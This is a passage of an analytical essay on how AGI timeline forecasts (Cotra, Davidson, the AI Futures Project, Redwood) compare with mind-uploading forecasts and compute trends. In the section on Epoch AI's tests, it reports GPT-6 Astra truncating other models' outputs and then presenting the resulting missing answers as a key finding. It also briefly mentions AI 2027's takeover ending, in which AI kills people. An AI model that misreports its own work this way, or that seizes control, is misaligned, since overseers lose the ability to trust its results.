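In Cotra's model, people make all the progress until transformative AI arrives. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI on AI research. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, and its success attracts more investment. The automated research and the investment both speed up the growth of effective compute, which allows AI to take over more tasks.

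In the model's central setting, training an AI that could do every task in the economy takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI needs 100 times more effective compute to go from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and then another 10,000 times more to reach 100%. AI counts as able to do a task if handing it over would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

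Davidson's median for full automation was 2043, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. Progress since 2020 has been faster than both of them expected. Alexander notes that AI speeding up its own development cannot explain this, because until recently it hardly did so.

### Expected and measured growth

To find the error, Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which replaced the original assumptions with measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander gives the totals and the figures for algorithms. Dividing the totals by the algorithm figures gives the expected growth in physical computing power.

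| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They did not account for companies training each model for longer. About three quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from their forecasts of algorithmic progress.

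Crox's own figures, 2.5-fold expected growth and about 12-fold measured, make the error look larger. The 2.5 comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. In those settings, growth in the world economy, in the share of it spent on chips and in the share of chips used for training multiplies to about 1.9-fold a year, and better software accounts for most of the rest. The settings include very little improvement in computing per dollar. Alexander counts that improvement separately, and a gain of about 40% a year would explain the difference between Crox's expected 2.5 and Alexander's 3.6. For measured growth, both use threefold algorithmic progress, but Crox rounds the growth in physical computing to fourfold, while Alexander uses 3.6-fold.

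A simplified version of the forecast shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the starting point is GPT-3's 10²³ in 2020, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹³:

years needed = 13 / log₁₀(growth per year)

This takes about 23 years at 3.6-fold a year, which gives 2043, and about 13 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2033. Correcting only algorithmic progress gives 2034. If Cotra had used the image recognition figure without lowering it, the date would have been 2039, so her source added more to the error than her adjustment did. Alexander explains that algorithms improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on the hard tasks at the frontier.

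The requirement itself is far more uncertain than the growth rate, but it affects the date less than one might expect.

| FLOP required | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, a 1,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only three years. This is why Cotra's strange anchors distorted her forecast less than her critics expected. But the table assumes that growth never slows, which favours early dates. Companies cannot keep lengthening training runs, and Crox expected the cost of data centres to slow compute growth around 2030. Cotra's forecast also capped spending, which is one reason her median was later than 2043.

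Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but faster growth explains only part of the earlier date. Crox got late 2034 by updating only the growth rates, compared with about 2040 in the original central scenario. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, but admitted that this figure was hard to base on evidence. The guess implied that full automation would take only 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030. In the most aggressive scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which almost certainly won't happen.

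### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology for decades, rejected Cotra's entire method. He argued that the amount of computing done by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to what an engineered system needs, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so he expected AGI to arrive earlier than Cotra's median.

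Alexander thinks this conclusion was right but the reason for it was mostly wrong. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The main surprise came in 2024 with "reasoning" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander considers this change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. He also argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast.

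A reply to Alexander disputes both points. It argues that reasoning models were exactly what Yudkowsky meant, because they let companies improve AI quickly without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute between generations. By one estimate, training GPT-5 took only a little more than twice as much compute as training GPT-4. The reply also objects to averaging the anchors, because averaging cancels out random errors but does not help if the method has no connection to the truth. It adds that including an anchor based almost entirely on worms is a reason to trust the forecaster's other anchors less.

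The reply is stronger on the first point than Alexander allows. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Cotra's forecast was too slow whether this counts as a new method or as fast algorithmic progress. On the second point, the anchors did not cause most of the error, though that may have been luck. Nobody will know whether their average was reasonable until someone builds the system it was meant to describe.

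The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that Cotra's long report mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it did, even simulating evolution would eventually become affordable. He was wrong about which assumption mattered most, since hardware prices stayed close to her projection. But he also mentioned in passing that little research supported her figure for algorithms, which turned out to be the weak point.

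Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra used single values for the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline. He thought this made the forecast overconfident, and he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, and it would have given them a higher chance if she had treated the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain.

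### How fast algorithms improve

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes disputes the threefold figure, arguing that it mixes several kinds of improvement. One big improvement was the Transformer, the network design behind all leading language models, which replaced earlier designs around 2018. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year. Cotra assumed the same rate for all algorithmic progress.

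Byrnes attributes much of the remaining improvement to better training data. He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 from 2019 but costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and data for 8. These are rough guesses, chosen to multiply to 600. Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

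An experiment points to a similar rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, which is again 1.9-fold a year. But both results come from small models, and some improvements work much better in large ones.

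Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. A new design might save only 10% of the computing in a small training run but make a large run four times as efficient. Tests on small models would then understate progress at the frontier. The same effect can make progress look faster than it is. If researchers adopt the new design once and then train larger models every year, its advantage over the old design keeps growing. Byrnes argues that Epoch AI's method counts this growth as algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything new.

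The distinction matters for forecasts, though it hardly matters for past progress, since the models improved either way. If part of the threefold gain comes from training larger models, that part will shrink when the growth in computing slows, so a forecaster cannot simply multiply the two rates and extend the result.

| Source | What the rate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | All progress towards transformative AI | 1.3-fold |
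| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since the Transformer | 1.3-fold |
| Image recognition study | One benchmark, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Data and designs in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training of language models | about 3-fold |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | All efficiency gains, as of 2025 | about 4-fold |

AI companies have better data than outsiders, and recent disclosures support the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*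 (2026). Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

If training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, a frontier model in late 2026 would have used about 3 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic reached the frontier with less than a third of that. If effective compute still followed the 10.7-fold trend, Anthropic's algorithms and data must have improved more than threefold a year. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run. He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A forecast based on the size of the largest training run therefore leaves out much of the computing that drives progress.

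Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models suggests a more basic problem. A lower loss means better prediction. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but still scores below o3. So no single measure of effective compute can rank all four models correctly by both columns.

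Progress on the two measures has also sped up by different amounts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much, 机器之心 reports. A forecaster who uses loss would therefore conclude that algorithmic progress in 2026 was several times faster than before, while one who uses the index would conclude that it was only somewhat faster.

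### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its forecast dates for AGI several times since 2025, moving them both earlier and later. Its models still project effective compute, but they use the performance of current AI systems, not the brain, to estimate how much AGI would require.

The group became known for *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Lifland's own median for the scenario's "superhuman coder" was 2030.

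In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. With such a system, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Three months later the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's forecast at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Both forecasters had assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now thought it doubled every 4 and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

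*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier but added two other ways of estimating them, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three.

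The largest change came in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

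All of the group's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is a higher bar than the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

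| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The November dates depend heavily on one estimate that outsiders cannot check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The dates also apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the update, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

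The group also checks *AI 2027* against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. So the scenario overestimated the pace of progress when most other forecasts underestimated it.

### Current dates for AGI

Forecasters now mostly expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but they define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that compute-based models and prediction markets centre on the 2030s. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey the year before. Their median for the full automation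 of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. The two definitions therefore gave dates 69 years apart, whereas asking about the same milestone in a different way shifts estimates by only ten to 15 years.

Anthropic has given one of the earliest dates, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei describes this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction testable and concluded that it was unlikely to come true.

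| Who | When said | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI", as Amodei defines it | Early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | AI that matches humans at any intellectual task | 2029 |
| Crox | 2025 | AI able to do every task in the economy | About 2030 |
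| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 (median) |
| Moravec | 1999 | Machines that reason as well as people | About 2040 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |

None of these dates has passed, but shorter-term predictions give some idea of who has been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

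## Whether AGI forecasts repeat the errors of uploading forecasts

AGI forecasts repeat most of the errors that made uploading forecasts too early, yet the most influential compute-based forecast of AGI was too late. Forecasters in both fields studied computing power closely but knew much less about the other requirements. Those requirements came more slowly for uploading than the optimists expected, while AI algorithms improved faster than expected. The record of uploading is therefore a good reason to put wide error bars on AGI dates, but only a weak reason to move the dates later.

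### The argument from analogy

A sceptic about early AGI could argue like this:

1. Forecasters dated uploading by extending trends in computing power.
2. Those dates slipped because other requirements lagged behind.
3. Forecasters date AGI in the same way.
4. So the dates for AGI will slip too.

Some forecasters used computing power to predict when uploading would arrive. Kurzweil extended exponential trends, and the 2008 roadmap predicted only when the hardware would be ready. But Markram based his forecast on a simulated piece of rodent brain, Schons on the falling cost of mapping neurons, and the surveyed neuroscientists on their own judgement. The roadmap's slower hardware trend is also still on course, so extending a computing trend was not in itself the mistake.

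The claim that the dates slipped rests on only five missed dates from three people. Markram missed two for a whole human brain, and Dalrymple and Kaufman missed three for the worm. In each case, a shortage of knowledge or data about the nervous system was a large part of the reason, as the argument requires, though money and staff were also short.

Moravec, Cotra and Davidson based their AGI dates on computing power, but more recent forecasters rely on it less. The AI Futures Project starts from the length of the tasks that AI can already complete. Uploading forecasters have no comparable trend to extrapolate, because nobody has produced a series of steadily improving emulations.

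Even granting all this, the conclusion follows only if something in AI lags as neuroscience has. A sceptic in 2020 could have used the same argument to move Cotra's median from the 2050s to the 2070s, which would have made her forecast worse.

### Five errors and their direction

| Error | Example from uploading | Does it appear in AGI forecasts? | Effect on the AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a hardware date as an arrival date | The roadmap's "before mid-century" | Yes, though less when the forecast covers training | Too early |
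| Not knowing how much computing is required | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s to run a brain | Yes, with an even wider range | Either way |
| Leaving out a slow requirement | Proofreading; the strengths of synapses | Possibly | Too early |
| Taking success on a proxy for the goal | Eon's virtual fly | Yes, with benchmarks | Too early |
| Relying on people with an interest in the date | Markram's ten-year deadline | Yes, with the heads of AI companies | Mostly too early |

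Treating the date when hardware will be powerful enough as the date when the technology will arrive assumes that everything else will be ready by then. Readers of Moravec's 2010 hardware date made this mistake. The error is smaller in Cotra's forecast, because she counted the computing needed to train an AI system as well as to run it. AI gets its abilities from training, so a company that can afford enough training has met much of the requirement, whereas a laboratory that can afford to run a brain model still has to obtain the model. However, Cotra assumed that researchers would know what to train by the time they could afford to train it.

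Forecasters know about equally little about how much computing each goal needs. Estimates for running a human brain span 15 factors of ten, and Cotra's anchors for training span about 17. The uncertainty matters far less for AGI, because effective compute has grown so quickly:

- Brain emulation, at a tenfold gain every 6.4 years: 15 × 6.4 = 96 years from the lowest estimate to the highest
- AGI, at a 10.7-fold gain every year: 17 / log₁₀(10.7) = about 17 years

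The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AGI. The rate for emulation assumes a fixed budget, while the rate for AI includes growth in spending that cannot continue at this pace.

### Slow requirements in AI research

The ability to choose what to work on may play the same role in AGI forecasts as the strengths of synapses do in uploading forecasts, in that it is necessary, hard to measure and missing from the main trend. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test in which the company's model Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude achieved a speedup of about three times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. But Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

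Anthropic also tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. This suggests that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. If more computing and data could not produce good judgement, progress would have to wait for a new idea. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off yet.

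Human attention is already in short supply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so twice as much output would fill the week. Connectomics had the same problem when faster microscopes left proofreaders with more to correct. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, but these help only as far as employees can trust them.

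Researchers disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on computing and other kinds of work. Speeding up all the staff would help more. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Redwood guessed that AI progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. If that gain was the fourfold one in Redwood's title, Anthropic's estimate implies a fortyfold gain, eight times Redwood's figure. With so much disagreement, a forecaster who assumes that AI will speed up its own development can arrive at almost any date.

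New algorithms may also depend on computing power. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides advances into those that help models of any size and those that help only large ones. Adding three of the first kind to a small version of GPT-2 had the same effect as using 3.5 times as much computing power. The Transformer had the effect of 10 to 50 times as much, but only at large scale. The evidence is thin, since it comes from experiments on one small model and a reading of the literature. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s.

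If Josephson is right, a slowdown in computing would also slow progress in algorithms, and both would delay AGI past the dates forecast by extending the two trends. But buying more computers would also help AI researchers find the knowledge they lack. Faster computers haven't helped neuroscientists in the same way, because they don't measure synapses.

### Benchmarks and real work

Some uploading enthusiasts have mistaken neuron counts and lifelike videos for signs of an emulation. In AI, the usual proxy for ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers can score easily and companies can train their models to do well on. A forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores to the human level predicts when AI will match humans on the benchmark, which may be well before it can do the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

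In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

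Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had just announced Fable 5.2's score of 174 on that index as a record, above what the earlier trend predicted. So AI can be ahead of the trend on a capabilities index and still fall short of the employee standard, as the analogy with uploading would suggest.

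The results are biased in the other direction, however. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually draw an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and dropped the task from the test. If the staff keep dropping tasks that AI has mastered, AI will fail everything on the list until no tasks are left. The test also covers only one small organisation, whose work is unusually exacting.

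A gap between proxy and goal need not delay AGI for long. Redwood Research guesses that the tasks AI can handle inside an AI company are only half as long as those it can handle in METR's tests. In June, Anthropic put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months, so that gap amounts to a delay of about four months. Skills that the tests leave out could take longer. Redwood expects a long tail of them, and thinks one to four years could pass between the full automation of engineering and AI that can do almost anything.

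Vague definitions make it easier to confuse a proxy with the goal. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. This definition excludes most jobs, because computer tasks are only part of the work. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered questions about machines that beat people at every task, and Fable 5.2 is nowhere near that. Someone will probably announce AGI, as Andregg announced an uploaded fly, while others think it has not arrived.

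### Forecasters with something to gain

Anthropic, which sells AI and raises money to build more of it, has published one of the earliest dates for AGI. In late 2025 Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. Redwood also noticed that Anthropic had told the US government in a submission that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but wrote "we expect" them by early 2027 in its blog post about the submission. People drop the conditions from uploading forecasts in the same way, though usually when repeating someone else's forecast.

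One of Amodei's shorter-term predictions has already failed. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Redwood judged that this had not happened. In May 2026, eight months after the deadline, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code. The prediction was wrong by months, whereas Dalrymple's 99.8% prediction for the worm is more than six years overdue. The share of code written by AI is also a poor proxy for how much AI speeds up work. When AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, employees there reported working only 20–40% faster.

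Redwood has also been wrong, but by underestimating AI progress. It extended METR's trend and expected AI to complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic, METR had already found by June that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. This shows that independent forecasters can be wrong too, but it does not make "powerful AI" by early 2027 likely.

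Forecasters' interests do not always favour early dates, either. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that critics regularly accuse AI forecasters of placing AGI early enough that they will live to benefit from it, or so late that nobody can check. Since a critic can find a motive for any date, a forecaster's past accuracy is better evidence than their motives. Company leaders' past forecasts have been too optimistic, and most other people's have been too pessimistic.

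### Where AI differs from brain emulation

An emulation has to match a particular brain, or at least a typical one of its species, while an AI system only has to work. Different sets of connection strengths can produce the same behaviour, as in the worm. A modeller who chose the wrong set would have failed to emulate the animal, but an AI developer could use any set that worked. Training finds such a set by automatically adjusting the strengths until the output is good enough. AI developers therefore don't face the measurement problem that has held up emulation of the worm for forty years.

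Partial success in AI also earns money. Customers pay for a model that can do some of their work, but few people would pay for a third of a mouse connectome. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the latter rate, Anthropic spends the Human Brain Project's ten-year budget in about a week. This spending funds many attempts, though it does not directly produce understanding.

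Companies release new AI models every few months, so AI forecasters find out quickly when they are wrong. The AI Futures Project revised its dates repeatedly within a year, whereas Dalrymple's 99.8% forecast took more than eight years to resolve. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI because its goal was better defined. That goal is still better defined, but AI forecasts are now easier to check, because AI researchers have several imperfect measures of progress while emulation researchers have hardly any intermediate results.

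AI is also doing part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. Claude "led" about 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but Claude did none of it entirely on its own.

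These ratings come from the product they describe, and no outsider has published a check of them. The remaining 74% may also include the slowest parts of the work, so the index could climb quickly and then stall. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

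### Why the main forecast was too late

Cotra's forecast so far looks too late, even though most of the five errors push dates earlier, because her low figure for algorithmic progress outweighed them. Alexander adds that her smaller errors happened to point the same way. But if the slow requirements turn out to be severe and AGI arrives only in the 2050s, her date will have been right because two large mistakes cancelled out.

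Forecasters in both fields worked hardest on hardware, the input with the best data, and guessed at the input with the worst, which was algorithms for Cotra and neuroscience for Sandberg. For each, the uncertainty about the date came largely from the input they guessed at. This habit does not indicate whether the date will be too early or too late.

Alexander warns against treating that uncertainty as reassuring, because an unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction. Some critics of Cotra's report reasoned that, since nobody can forecast AGI reliably, people could carry on as if it were far away. Her forecast turned out to put AGI too late, which left less time to prepare than it implied.

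### How far the uploading record should move an AGI forecast

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is false than if it is true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, and that uploading dates are 90% likely to keep slipping if AGI is far away and 80% likely if it is near. Learning that the dates keep slipping should then lower that 50% to about 47%.

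chance that AGI is near = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47

The repeated slipping of uploading forecasts lowers a 50% belief that AGI is near to 47%. The change is small because uploading would probably be late whether or not a company is about to build AGI, since nobody can reliably read a synapse's strength from an image. The slipping is slightly more likely if AGI is far away, because it may mean that people who forecast from computing trends are generally too optimistic.

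| Chance of slipping if AGI is far | Chance of slipping if AGI is near | Belief in near AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 47% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |

To justify the bottom row, a sceptic would have to explain why uploading would usually have arrived when forecast if AGI were near, and it is hard to see why it would.

Direct evidence about AI can easily outweigh this. If progress as fast as that of the past two years were 60% likely when AGI is near and 20% likely when it is far, seeing that progress would raise the 47% to 73%. The 60% and 20% are also invented, but a threefold difference is easier to defend for evidence about AI than for evidence about microscopes and worms.

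### Evidence that would count for more

Many weak analogies could together provide strong evidence. Suppose ten technologies had slipped as uploading has, each independently, with a 90% chance of slipping if AGI is far off and an 80% chance if it is near. The belief in near AGI would then fall from 50% to 24%. But people tend to remember the technologies that disappointed them. A fair test would include every forecast that extended a hardware trend to a new ability, including the successful ones, and would choose them before looking at the results. Moravec's dates for cheap computers would count as hits only if the forecast was for the computers, and as misses if somebody had used them to predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

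Forecasters could also make their dates easier to test. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the idea of a "falsifiable design" from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wanted anyone proposing an untested technology to list the assumptions that nobody has checked in a laboratory, along with experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. AGI forecasters could do the same by naming the requirement they expect to take longest to meet and saying what it should look like in a year.

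Redwood Research came close to this when it said it would raise its 6% probability for early 2027 to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI had made research engineers roughly three times as productive and could usually complete tasks of several weeks. The productivity gain was hard to measure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood was not convinced by the poll result.

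The most telling evidence would be a repeat of what happened in brain emulation, where the computers arrived without the abilities. The sceptic's analogy will look much stronger if computing power and benchmark scores stay on trend through 2028 while AI still fails at ordinary research work. Epoch AI's test could show this if its staff keep counting the tasks they have already handed over. An earlier result is due by July 2027, when Redwood would count Anthropic's prediction as false if AI clearly cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most office jobs that people can do remotely.

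## Whether advanced AI would bring mind uploading forward

Some forecasters expect mind uploading soon because they expect AGI to arrive first and do most of the research. AI could greatly speed up the work done on computers, but growing, staining and imaging tissue takes time however clever the researcher is. The most detailed estimate puts the first human emulation at least about a year after AGI, though several of its inputs are guesses and it allows for very few failed experiments.

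### Dates that depend on AGI

In a June 2025 mailing-list post, *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, Clark (2025) wrote that *AI 2027* lists brain uploading as an "emerging technology" in April 2028 and an existing one that October. Neither date appears in the scenario's narrative, so Clark probably took them from a graphic on its website. In the ending where AI takes over, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in mid-2030 robots scan the brains of the people the AI has killed and store the copies "for future study or revival" (*AI 2027*). Nobody runs these copies, so they are scans rather than emulations. In the other ending, a footnote mentions uploading as something governments would have to decide whether to allow.

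Such details should not be read as separate forecasts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland says the group perhaps should have included more strange events, even though any particular one probably wouldn't happen.

A date of this kind has two parts:

uploading date = AGI date + time from AGI to emulation

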